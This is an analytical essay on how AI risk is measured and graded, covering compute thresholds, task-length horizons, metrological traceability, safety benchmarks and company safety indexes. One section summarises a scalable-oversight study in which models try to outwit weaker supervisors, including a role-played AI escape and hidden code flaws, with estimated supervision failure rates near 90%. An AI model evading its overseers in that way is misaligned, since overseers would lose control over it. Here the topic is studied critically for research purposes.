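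In *Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework*, Liu (2026) models "intelligence entropy", the disorder that builds up in teams of AI agents, as S = S₀e^(αt), where S₀ is the initial disorder and α is its growth rate. S is a composite score with no unit. Liu calls the principle engineering guidance and warns that equating it with thermodynamic entropy would create false expectations of "precise measurement".

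The warning appears beside a formal stability proof, which could easily create those expectations. The proof shows that disorder shrinks if the strength of the corrective measures exceeds the growth rate, adjusted for the model's capability. The same is true of anything that grows exponentially, such as debt, so the proof cannot show that disorder among AI agents grows this way. Liu's stronger evidence is a set of plain percentages from about 100,000 trials. Under basic conditions, 69% to 98% of messages between agents silently failed to get through. Once a verification step was in place, almost none failed silently.

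### The Compton constant

Before the first nuclear test in 1945, the physicist Arthur Compton is said to have concluded that the explosion was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) names the Compton constant after him and defines it as the probability that a powerful AI will escape human control. Its four authors include Max Tegmark, a physics professor at MIT who campaigns on AI safety. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that Tegmark had calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

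The paper's main text gives no such forecast. It describes contests in which one language model tries to supervise another that is out to outwit it. The four games were the party game Mafia, a debate before a judge, a search for flaws deliberately hidden in computer code, and a role-played attempt by an AI to escape from a fictional company. Engels and colleagues rated the players on the Elo system used in chess and fitted lines to the results. They then estimated how well a chain of supervisors would do if each one oversaw a somewhat stronger model.

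For a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability between the first supervisor and the final model, the estimated success rates were 51.7% in the debates, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in the escape game. The last two are failure rates of about 90%, which is presumably where the headline came from. A judge guessing at random would succeed in half the debates, so 51.7% is barely better than no supervision.

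These estimates assume a particular gap in ability, independent steps in the chain, and trends that continue without levelling off. The models followed instructions to play a villain and had no special training in deception. In the escape game, another language model narrated events and decided whether the AI had escaped. Engels and colleagues call their settings simplified and say the method would estimate the Compton constant if applied to more realistic ones.

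"Constant" is a misleading word for the result, because the chance of losing control of an AI depends on the system and the precautions around it, whereas a physical constant such as the speed of light is the same everywhere. Sources also disagree about the historical figure. Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, put Compton's estimate at less than 3 in 100,000, while The Guardian gives slightly less than one in three million, about ninety times lower.

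Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the percentage because "we feel good about it" is not enough. That is a fair demand, but critics can challenge a calculation only if they can see its assumptions. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* repeated the 90% but mentioned neither the games nor the gap in ability. This is only one article, but it illustrates how easily people can repeat a percentage without its conditions.

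### Compute and task length as stand-ins for risk

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. For a typical language model, engineers estimate it as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁵ operations.

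The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, so its provider must meet the duties in Article 55. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists this threshold as in force in September 2026. In the United States, an executive order under President Biden required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order has since been revoked, but a 2025 California law uses the same figure to define frontier models.

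Regulators picked compute largely for convenience. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that governments often learn what a model can do only after training or even release. Developers, however, can estimate compute in advance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring compute and that data-centre operators may be able to verify it. A high threshold also spares small developers, because few companies can afford training runs of that size.

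Compute's link to risk is weaker. Algorithms improve, so developers need fewer operations each year to reach a given level of ability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how developers can also stay below a threshold by distilling a strong model's abilities into a cheaper one, or by fine-tuning an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. *Beyond Training* suggests that letting models do more computation while answering might reduce the training compute needed for some capability from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁴, and notes that neither the European nor the American threshold covers this extra computation. Compute also doesn't measure how many people use a model or what they use it for.

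Experts disagree about compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and considers fixed thresholds shortsighted. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), some researchers support compute thresholds, some reject them, and others would combine them with measures more closely tied to risk.

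Compute is an imperfect proxy, and it seems best to combine a compute threshold with another way to catch dangerous models below it. The European Commission, for example, can designate such models individually. The threshold can then tolerate some errors, provided it only triggers closer inspection. Compute is nearly worthless as a safety claim, because a developer who announced that a model had used only 9 × 10²⁴ operations would reveal almost nothing about what it might do.

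Task length has a similar strength and weakness. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives skilled people a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. In August 2025 METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 4.5 hours. It used this result to help argue that the model was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through several specific routes, including automating AI research. Later models can handle much longer tasks.

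The hour is a sound unit, but readers can misunderstand whose time the horizon measures. It is the time a person would need for the task, and the model may finish in minutes. The horizon also depends on the chosen success rate, and is several times shorter at 80% reliability. A short horizon gives some reassurance about dangers that require long, complicated projects, but less about harms that take one step, such as a single dangerous answer. A long horizon shows that a model is capable, but not whether it would use that capability harmfully.

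### Bits per joule

Some researchers use physical units for AI much more carefully. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes measuring how many bits an AI system learns about its environment, or how many bits of control it has over that environment, per joule of energy. These are measures of efficiency, not safety. They are connected to physics by Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. At room temperature, that implies a benchmark of about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule.

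Their worked example compares two small language models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The larger model predicts text better, so it could encode a passage in 2.98 bits per token instead of 3.44. Over a billion tokens of test text, it would save about 450 million bits. Training it took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more, which gives a gain of about 0.1 bits per joule. If the test text were two billion tokens long, the gain would be 0.2 bits per joule for the same models and training energy.

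Takahashi and Hayashi describe their numbers as "benchmark-relative rather than universal" and ask researchers to report what energy they counted, the baseline, the time period and the estimation method. Even when the denominator is in real joules, two results are comparable only if these choices match.

More ambitious theories need similar care. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) defines intelligence as goal-directed work per nat of irreversibly processed information, but someone still has to decide which work serves the goal.

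### Whether technical decoration persuades readers

A measure can be flawed without its name making anyone trust it more. The experiments closest to testing whether names have this effect come from outside AI. In *The Nonsense Math Effect*, Kimmo Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of research from two abstracts, one in anthropology and one in sociology. One abstract had an extra sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense in context. Participants tended to rate that abstract more highly, but those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine showed no such effect.

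Deena Weisberg and colleagues found a similar effect with scientific language in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008). They wrote good and bad explanations of psychological findings and added irrelevant brain science to some of them. People without training and students on a neuroscience course found the explanations with brain science more satisfying, especially when the explanations were bad. Neuroscience experts did not. Several later studies replicated the effect among non-experts.

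The appeal of irrelevant neuroscience may extend to other sciences. Emily Hopkins and colleagues (2016) tested explanations from fields ranging from physics to social science and found that people preferred those with irrelevant details from a more fundamental field, such as chemistry in an explanation from biology. A term like "entropy" could make an explanation more appealing in the same way if readers take it as a deeper account of why a model misbehaves. But Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) found that irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychology more appealing than irrelevant material from the prestigious "hard" sciences did, so the prestige of physics may not be enough by itself to produce the effect.

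The evidence that visual decoration persuades people is weaker. A 2016 study by Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported that trivial graphs strengthened people's belief that a drug worked. Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen (2018) ran four replications and could not reproduce the effect. Text with a chart was sometimes less persuasive than the text alone.

None of these experiments tested AI regulators. The participants were mostly students and online volunteers, though one experiment included specialists in the relevant science. They rated explanations, research or products, and did not have to decide whether to accept a safety claim and defend that decision. The results for trained readers suggest that a regulator's technical staff would be harder to impress than its lawyers, but that is an extrapolation.

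A test of ethical entropy would also need a different design from Eriksson's. He added a nonsense equation to an abstract and left the rest intact, whereas replacing "99.7% safe" with "0.02 nats" removes information. To isolate the effect of the name, researchers would have to show all participants the five shares and add the entropy figure for only half of them.

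## What metrological traceability requires and what AI tests lack

Two laboratories can compare their results in joules because each can show how its instruments relate to the same reference. The International Vocabulary of Metrology defines this property, metrological traceability, as a result's connection to a stated reference through a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations, each contributing to the measurement uncertainty". To calibrate an instrument, someone compares it with a standard of known value and records the difference and the uncertainty of the comparison.

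The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has adopted this definition as policy. Possolo, Bruce and Watters explain in *Metrological Traceability* that only results can be traceable, not instruments, laboratories or companies. A company that pays NIST to calibrate its scale must still document how it used the scale and how much uncertainty that added.

### From a shop scale to the kilogram

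Suppose a supermarket scale reads 1.000 kg for a bag of apples. Hockert, in *The Role of NIST in U.S. Legal Metrology*, lists the links behind such a reading. An inspector has tested the scale with portable "field standard weights" (Quality Digest, 2022). A state laboratory has compared those weights with its own standards, which are linked to NIST's. NIST's *Certificate of Metrological Traceability* for the state of Washington confirms that the state's laboratory has shown an unbroken chain of traceability, documented its uncertainties and passed proficiency tests.

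The kilogram is at the top, and since 2019 its definition has rested on a fixed value of the Planck constant, a constant of nature. Some institutes put the definition into practice with a Kibble balance, which compares a weight with an electromagnetic force, and others work out the mass of all the atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere. The results disagree too much for each institute to rely on its own, so an international committee averages the last three comparisons, according to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* gives the average in force since March 2026 a standard uncertainty of 20 micrograms. Even the reference for mass depends partly on an agreement that a committee revises as new results come in.

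Standard uncertainty is the standard deviation of the possible error. If several independent errors add directly, the variance of the total is the sum of their variances, and a variance is the square of a standard uncertainty:

u² = u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²

Uncertainties of 3 g and 4 g combine to 5 g, not 7 g, because the errors partly cancel on average. The table applies the rule to the apples. The first figure comes from the BIPM and the others are illustrative.

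| Link | Uncertainty it adds | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus kilogram | 0.02 mg | 0.02 mg |
| NIST's standard | 0.03 mg | 0.04 mg |
| State laboratory's standard | 0.2 mg | 0.2 mg |
| Inspector's weight | 30 mg | 30 mg |
| Shop scale | 1,000 mg | 1,000 mg |

Metrologists call such a table an uncertainty budget. The shopper's apples weigh 1 kg to within about 2 g, at 95% confidence, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the scale. The shopper would therefore benefit from a better scale but not from a kilogram standard ten times as accurate.

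An error of 2 g hardly matters when weighing apples, but it would for saffron. Possolo and colleagues stress that a traceable result may still be unfit for its purpose because its uncertainty is too large. NIST's policy makes the provider of a result responsible for supporting a claim of traceability and the user responsible for assessing it. Shoppers rarely assess the claim themselves, but they can look for the approval sticker that, as NIST describes, an inspector leaves on the scale. The sticker is simple, but an official who doubted it could retrace the chain of calibrations behind it.

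### The same chain for a harmful-answer rate

A safety test starts with a count, and a count needs a standard for what is being counted. Possolo and colleagues give the example of a technician who finds 63 neutrophils, a type of immune cell, among 100 white blood cells. Tracing the 63 to its unit, the number 1, is trivial, but the technician also needs a standard for what counts as a neutrophil, such as a varied set of reference images, and should report an uncertainty of about 8 cells. By the same reasoning, a developer who finds 3 harmful answers in 1,000 needs a standard for "harmful", and the count is uncertain by about 1.7.

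| Link | What it needs | What exists or could stand in |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | An agreed population to sample from | Random samples of real conversations |
| Automated grader | Human labels for a random sample of the same answers | Developers can collect these now |
| Human raters | Answers with agreed labels | A reference collection held by a measurement institute |
| Definition of harm | One written definition for all developers | A definition in a technical standard |

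The grader is the easiest link to calibrate. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents free software that compares a grader's labels with human labels on a random sample, then corrects averages, intervals and comparisons for the grader's bias. The sample has to be large when harms are rare. Suppose people check 200 of the 997 answers that the grader passed and find nothing harmful. The grader could still have missed 13 harmful answers, because a sample of 200 would include none of them about one time in twenty. The true count would be 16 instead of the 3 that the grader flagged.

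The human labels now serve as the reference, but the chain breaks there because the raters have no shared standard of their own. Agreement between raters is only partly reassuring, since two scales from the same factory can agree perfectly and both read 5 g too high. Chemists address this problem by buying certified reference materials, samples whose properties an institute has established with a stated uncertainty. An institute could similarly keep a collection of AI answers labelled by specialists, with a confidence level for each label. NIST did something comparable for a ginkgo reference material, where scientists identified the plant from its DNA and graded their confidence on a scale from "ambiguous" to "most confident". Developers could all test their raters and graders on the institute's collection, which would have to be kept private and renewed so that they couldn't tune their graders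 to it.

Specialists cannot label a reference collection without a definition of harm. If each developer writes its own definition, each traceability chain ends at a company policy, and two developers with complete chains could still report different rates for identical answers. The shared reference need not be a unit like the kilogram. In 2015 the International Committee for Weights and Measures decided that certain isotope measurements, which laboratories could not yet trace to the standard units, should be traceable to internationally recognised materials instead. European standards bodies could similarly specify a definition of harm and a reference collection under the AI Act.

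The prompts need a reference too. Real conversations could supply a sample, but privacy rules limit access to them, and ordinary users may not write the prompts that an attacker would.

An uncertainty budget can show which link deserves the most work. For 3 harmful answers in 1,000, random sampling of prompts adds a standard uncertainty of 0.17 percentage points. Suppose the grader adds 0.3 points and disagreement between raters another 0.2. If the errors are independent, the total is √(0.17² + 0.3² + 0.2²), or about 0.4 points, which is more than the reported rate of 0.3%. Ten times as many prompts would reduce the total only to 0.36. (An analyst would need a lopsided interval for a rate this close to zero, but the priorities would be the same.)

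### What researchers and measurement institutes report

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found few attempts at traceable calibration. Only 79 (38%) based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. A pass-or-fail proportion was the main or only result in 166 (79%), and 143 (68%) tested single exchanges instead of longer conversations. Nearly all (198, or 94%) acknowledged uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those benchmarks gave a principled reason for their levels. The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and advise readers to treat the exact counts as indicative.

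One exception they name is MEDFAIR, a medical benchmark that links fairness scores to established measures of clinical performance. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) argues that metrological concepts apply directly to clinical AI because such a system in effect measures a patient's condition. Doctors can often check that measurement later, for example by comparing an AI reading of a scan with a biopsy, whereas developers seldom find out what someone did with a harmful answer.

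Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, finds "little in the way of metrology" in AI evaluation. Hardware measurements, such as the energy a system uses, can be traced to standard units fairly easily. For behaviour, Perrier looks to psychometrics, the branch of psychology that infers hidden traits from patterns of test answers. Measuring something also assumes that it stays much the same in the meantime, but developers keep updating their models. The paper outlines a research programme and doesn't establish that a scale for safety is possible. Perrier concedes that even capability may not fit on a single scale, since one model can be better than another at some tasks and worse at others.

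Many AI scientists agree that AI risk is poorly measured. In *Singapore Consensus*, which sets out research priorities after a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) say that current methods generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. They expect better metrology to reduce the need for large safety margins, which would give developers a commercial reason to pay for it. For example, if a measurement has an uncertainty of 0.4 percentage points, a developer can hardly show that its model is below a cut-off of 0.5%, however safe the model is.

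NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is working on these problems. Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that evaluators often don't state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement was valid. They list how to use AI graders reliably as an open question. In early 2026 the center sought comments on a draft guide to automated testing, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors, according to Executive Gov. A companion publication by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) provides statistical models that separate the sources of variation in a score and estimate the difficulty of each question.

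These documents should make the arithmetic behind a safety claim more reliable, but creating a shared reference for harm is a separate task. Some of NIST's other work favours flexibility over comparability. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that a draft framework NIST released in August helps organisations build their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. NIST's online catalogue of AI metrics has two entries for "attack success rate". One is the share of cases in which an attacker correctly links a person to data, and the other is the percentage of adversarial inputs that a system misclassifies. According to the catalogue, a listing is not an endorsement or validation.

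The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) wants to extend traceability to the whole life of an AI system, from its training data to its outputs. NPL's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* offers standard data sets, testing and methods for estimating uncertainty. It also acknowledges that metrology institutes lack the money and staff of large technology companies, that most have little expertise in the social effects of AI, and that continuing checks on whether AI systems conform to standards probably fall outside their role. An institute like NPL could therefore hold the reference collection, but a regulator or auditor would have to inspect the developers.

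### A certificate for a compliance score

*Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) proposes an "uncertainty certificate" for AI scores, similar to the certificate that accompanies a calibrated instrument. The paper builds on a method that rates a predictive model's accuracy, explainability and robustness and combines the ratings into one compliance score. The certificate identifies the model and the test data, and records the component scores, how their errors vary together, the combined score with its interval, and the settings needed to repeat the calculation. It also includes a digital signature and a deadline for retesting the system.

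To calculate the interval, they draw a new set of test cases at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recompute every component on that same set. They do this 2,000 times. The results show how much each component varies and whether the components tend to rise and fall together, which is their covariance. For a combined score that multiplies two scores A and B, the variance is approximately

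B² var(A) + A² var(B) + 2AB cov(A, B)

The last term is zero if the errors are independent, which leaves a simple sum as in the shop-scale example. Scores from the same test cases are rarely independent. In simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 94% to 97% of the time when the calculation included the covariance, and 80% to nearly 100% of the time when it didn't.

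Their worked example simulates two checks on an AI agent, one before it acts and one afterwards. The checks score 0.937 and 0.862, and the product is 0.808, with a 95% interval of 0.768 to 0.847. The decision rule compares the whole interval with a threshold. The system passes at a threshold of 0.75 because the entire interval is above it. At 0.80, the interval straddles the threshold, so the decision goes to someone for review. The system would fail if the whole interval were below the threshold. If they had assumed independence, the interval would have been 0.773 to 0.843, and the system would have passed at a threshold of 0.77 when the evidence didn't support a pass.

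With the running example's cut-off of 0.5%, a model that gave 3 harmful answers in 1,000 would go to review under this rule, but one that gave 30 in 10,000, the same rate, would pass. In a test of 1,000 prompts, a model would pass only if it gave no harmful answers, since even one would put the upper limit at about 0.56%. A regulator who saw only "pass" or "review" would thus get a result that depends on the amount of evidence, unlike a green light for any rate under 0.5%.

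The certificate's interval covers random variation in the test cases but not the choice of test. To measure robustness, Sokolov and colleagues disturb the model's inputs, and in the simulated example a different kind of disturbance raised the combined scores by 1.1 to 3.4 times the width of their intervals. The certificate specifies the kind of disturbance, but a reader who looks only at the interval would miss its effect. The score also has no outside reference. The certificate documents uncertainty by reporting how stable the score is under resampling, but traceability requires a comparison with a standard, which a calibration certificate reports.

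### A traceable test can measure the wrong thing

Traceability makes results comparable, but it doesn't ensure construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept it is named after. For example, the classifier used to measure ethical entropy agreed closely with human raters, but the formula gives a uniformly harmful model a perfect score.

Yu and colleagues describe safety scores as proxies of proxies. Researchers first turn an idea such as "safety" into a set of prompts, then reduce the answers to a number. The review's authors suggest a partial remedy, which is to multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Their example is Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. It failed to refuse 4.9% of hateful requests and 15.2% of sexual ones, a threefold difference. But sexual requests were over forty times as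 common in a collection of real conversations. The estimated frequency is therefore about 7 in 100,000 queries for hateful content and 900 in 100,000 for sexual content. (The paper prints about 120 for the latter, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

Weighting test results by severity and exposure brings a score closer to what users encounter, but it still doesn't measure actual harm. Yu and colleagues used severity and estimated exposure to weight results in a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health. For one type of crisis, the calculated potential harm was 14 times as high for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, although 12.5% of each model's responses fell below the quality threshold. Most of the gap came from assumptions about how many teenagers use each company's products. The researchers say the result does not estimate clinical harm.

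Some fields of engineering have managed without first settling what a quantity "really" is. The procedure for measuring Rockwell C hardness, for example, also defines it. A machine presses a diamond cone into metal with prescribed forces. The scale starts at 100 and subtracts one point for every 0.002 mm of permanent depth, so a dent 0.08 mm deep gives a hardness of 60. Possolo and colleagues treat Rockwell C hardness as ordinal, like a letter grade, yet laboratories can compare results by testing the same reference blocks. For the simpler Mohs scale, a geologist finds out which of ten reference minerals, from talc to diamond, will scratch a specimen.

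Hardness numbers are useful because engineers have learned what they predict, such as how well a part resists wear. They could learn this only because different workshops were measuring the same thing. On this view, AI evaluators should standardise a test first, then learn what its scores predict by comparing them with later incidents. Until the evidence supported a claim about safety in general, they would report only "a harmful-answer rate of 0.3% under protocol X".

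This is a good argument for standard tests, but the comparison with hardness has limits. Unlike steel, AI models can adapt to published tests, so a protocol for AI would need new prompts in each edition, with some unpublished ones carried over so that evaluators could compare editions. Engineers can also find out what hardness predicts by breaking as many steel samples as they like. Nobody can do the same for rare disasters, so evaluators could probably validate a standard test for common harms long before they could for catastrophic ones.

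### Whether readers notice a missing chain

If readers ignore traceability, a developer gains little trust by paying for it. NPL argues that traceable methods help build public confidence, but its position paper offers no experimental evidence. A fair experiment would give all readers the same 0.3% figure and vary whether the grader had a documented human check. It would also include a version with only an official-sounding phrase, such as "traceable to national standards", to test whether the phrase alone raised trust as much as the evidence did.

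Possolo and colleagues warn that a NIST test report number does not prove traceability, and that customers must not use calibration results to imply that NIST endorses a product. NIST probably issues these warnings because some people treat its name as a substitute for the chain of calibrations that traceability requires.

Most shoppers never ask about the chain of calibrations behind a scale, and they don't need to, because an inspector with legal powers has tested it against known weights. The EU's AI Office also has legal powers to inspect, but it has no agreed set of reference answers for testing a developer's grader.

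## Single scores and letter grades

A single risk score depends on many tests, and checking how a developer graded even one of them is hard. Someone who sees only the total or its letter grade cannot tell what went into it or how much each result counted.

### Five steps from tests to a grade

An index maker chooses the tests, puts the results on one scale, gives each a weight, combines them with an aggregation rule such as an average, and divides the range of totals into grades. Each step involves a value judgement. These judgements are unusually easy to find in the Systemic Risk Index, the dashboard that Emmerson and colleagues tested with 21 users, because it displays a score for every benchmark. It rates 18 models from nine companies on 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks. The benchmarks cover the four systemic risks that the EU's code of practice prioritises: chemical, biological,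 radiological and nuclear harm; cyber-attacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation.

The choice of tests can reverse a ranking. On the three cyber benchmarks that count towards the grade, Anthropic's models came first with 73 points out of 100 and Mistral's last with 10. On another benchmark, which consists of legitimate security questions and counts refusals as failures, Mistral scored 99 and Anthropic 55. The researchers display this result but leave it out of the grade, since refusing legitimate questions doesn't help attackers. That is reasonable for an index of systemic risk, but a hospital's security team might want the opposite ranking.

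Putting the results on one scale requires commensuration, which means measuring different things in a common unit. One manipulation benchmark measures how differently a model rates democratic and autocratic leaders, and a cyber benchmark measures how much it helps with an attack. Both produce a score from 0 to 100, so some amount of political bias counts as much as some amount of working attack code.

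An index maker who uses equal weights still decides how much each test counts by choosing how to group the tests. The published totals match a simple average of the four risk scores, each of which matches a simple average of that risk's graded benchmarks. Manipulation has eleven graded benchmarks, while loss of control has only one, a set of forced-choice questions about such things as whether the model wants power or survival. That questionnaire therefore makes up a quarter of the total, eleven times as much as any one manipulation benchmark.

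The rule for combining scores determines whether a good result can make up for a bad one. Google's models scored 97 on direct requests for help with chemical or biological harm, but 25 on requests for help specific enough to be of practical use. The average is 61, which earns a B−. A geometric mean, the square root of the two scores multiplied together, would give 49, and taking the lowest score would give 25.

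The last step is to choose the cut-offs. The index has fifteen grades from F− to A+, and the published scores fit fifteen bands of equal width. With those bands, a B+ starts just above 73.3, so Anthropic's total of 73.5 is barely a B+. American teachers often give a C for 73%, so a reader used to that scale would take the B+ to mean a much higher score.

EuroSafeAI had already published an index with different tests and cut-offs. Its *Research Output* gave the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro 70 points and a B on tests of human rights, democracy, historical accuracy and socially harmful requests. In the Systemic Risk Index the same model averages 60, which is a B− but would have been a C under the earlier cut-offs. EuroSafeAI labels the earlier scores preliminary but presents them under the heading "Safe AI Certificate". Emmerson and colleagues say their dashboard is not meant to certify anything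 as safe.

### Averages and worst cases

Models may have seen public benchmark questions during training, so the index counts only answers to altered versions. Four versions paraphrase the question, make it more or less formal, reframe it, or ask the model to reconsider its first answer. Another places the request in a realistic work setting, with background documents and some pressure to comply.

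The average rule gives the work settings half the weight in a model's score and the four variations together the other half. The worst-case rule takes the lowest score for each question and averages these minimums. All 18 models score 14 to 37 points lower under the worst-case rule than under the average rule.

| Model | Average | Worst case | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
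| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 49.3 | 23.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |

The last three models are practically tied on average, but Llama is about 14 points behind the other two in the worst case. Its answers vary much more between versions of the same question.

Under this rule, the score falls whenever a model answers some versions of a question safely and others unsafely. Suppose a model answers each of five versions safely 90% of the time, and its failures are independent. Its average score is 90%, but it answers all five versions safely only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. If it always failed on every version of the same questions, both scores would be 90%. The size of the fall depends on how inconsistent the model is, and a company that tested more versions would report a lower worst case for the same inconsistent model.

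The choice between scoring by the worst case or the average depends on which users the index maker has in mind. An attacker can keep rewording a request until something works, so the worst case is more relevant to deliberate misuse. Most people ask once, so the average is closer to what they will encounter.

The worst-case rule is also more sensitive to faulty questions, because an altered question that accidentally tests something else can still produce the lowest score and so determine the result for the original question. A human rater compared 96 altered questions with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm. For manipulation, only half of the paraphrases did, though the sample contained just eight.

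### How a weight on capability reverses a ranking

A model that helps attackers is more dangerous if it is also very capable. The dashboard lets users take this into account with a slider that sets w in the formula

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is the model's capability on a separate index, and w is the weight on capability, from 0 to 1. Only safety counts at w = 0, while at w = 1 only capability counts and the least capable model gets the best score. In between, the formula is a weighted geometric mean, so a very low value of either part lowers the overall score.

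Suppose model A has a safety score of 74 and a capability of 65, while model B has 48 and 36. With w = 0.5, A scores √(74 × 35), or about 51, and B scores √(48 × 64), or about 55.

| Weight on capability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74 (B+) | 48 (C) |
| 0.25 | 61 (B−) | 52 (C) |
| 0.5 | 51 (C) | 55 (C+) |
| 1 | 35 (D+) | 64 (B−) |

The two models' ranking reverses at a weight of about 0.42, although neither model has changed. Further testing could not show whether 0.4 or 0.45 is the right weight, because the choice depends on how much weaker safeguards someone would tolerate in a less capable model.

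A company can also improve its score, at any weight above zero, by releasing a less capable model that refuses no more harmful requests than before. Some people would welcome that incentive, while others would object that a score named after safety should reward safeguards. The slider at least makes this disagreement visible, but a regulator who wrote such a score into a rule would have to fix w, and that choice could decide which companies pass.

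### What users understood

The 21 users explored the dashboard freely, then rated 13 statements on a five-point scale. The table gives the number who chose 4 or 5.

| Statement | Users who agreed |
|---|---|
| I understand what the score represents | 20 |
| I can tell whether I am seeing an average or a worst case | 17 |
| I understand how that choice can change a company's ranking | 14 |
| The dashboard makes clear that one score can't show a company is "safe" | 12 |
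| I can tell a missing measurement from a poor result | 12 |
| I understand what the score does not represent | 10 |

Users were most sure about what the dashboard showed and least sure about what it left out. This is discouraging for a dashboard designed to expose its assumptions. But the answers are self-ratings from a small convenience sample, and even if the sample had been random, 10 out of 21 would be compatible with anything from about 28% to 68% of all users. No comparison group saw a plain leaderboard, so the survey cannot show whether the sliders and explanations helped.

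### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates what companies do, whereas the Systemic Risk Index rates how models answer. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew, using their own weights for the indicators. The institute converted the letters to numbers, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

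The conversion follows the American grade-point system, in which an A is 4.0, a B+ is 3.3 and an F is 0, so it treats an ordinal scale as an interval one. Because the domains have equal weights, information sharing, which includes whether a company answered the institute's own survey and endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, counts as much as the domain on preventing existential catastrophe.

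Letter grades made a small change in OpenAI's score look larger. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI scored 2.31 and got a C+, for which the cut-off is 2.3. In the July 2026 edition, it scored 2.28 and dropped to a C in the results table, though the grade is still C+ in the text of the same report. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C. The indicators and one member of the panel also changed between editions, so the 0.03 drop may have nothing to do with OpenAI's conduct.

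The scores in the table fit a rule of always rounding down to the next letter. If the institute had rounded to the nearest letter, Anthropic's 2.66 would have been a B−, and only Mistral would have failed, instead of Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek. Two of the report's main messages, that no company did better than a C+ and that companies on three continents failed, would then have been false, even though the experts' opinions were the same.

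The Future of Life Institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers cannot judge how much the experts disagreed. Confidentiality may make the experts more candid. The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what companies report, and that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice.

The AI Safety Index and the Systemic Risk Index cover the same nine companies, and both put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Mistral last. But the AI Safety Index ranks xAI seventh, with an F, and Meta fourth, while the worst-case ranking of the Systemic Risk Index puts xAI third, with a C+, and Meta seventh. Both results can be right, since a company can have weak governance and a model that refuses most harmful requests. Someone who remembers only that xAI got an F for safety will miss the difference between the two.

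### Grades relative to other models

AILuminate is a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry association that develops standard tests for AI. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the benchmark tests chatbots in 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime to bad financial advice. Each chatbot gets an overall grade from Poor to Excellent, meant for non-experts, and a separate grade for each hazard, meant for specialists.

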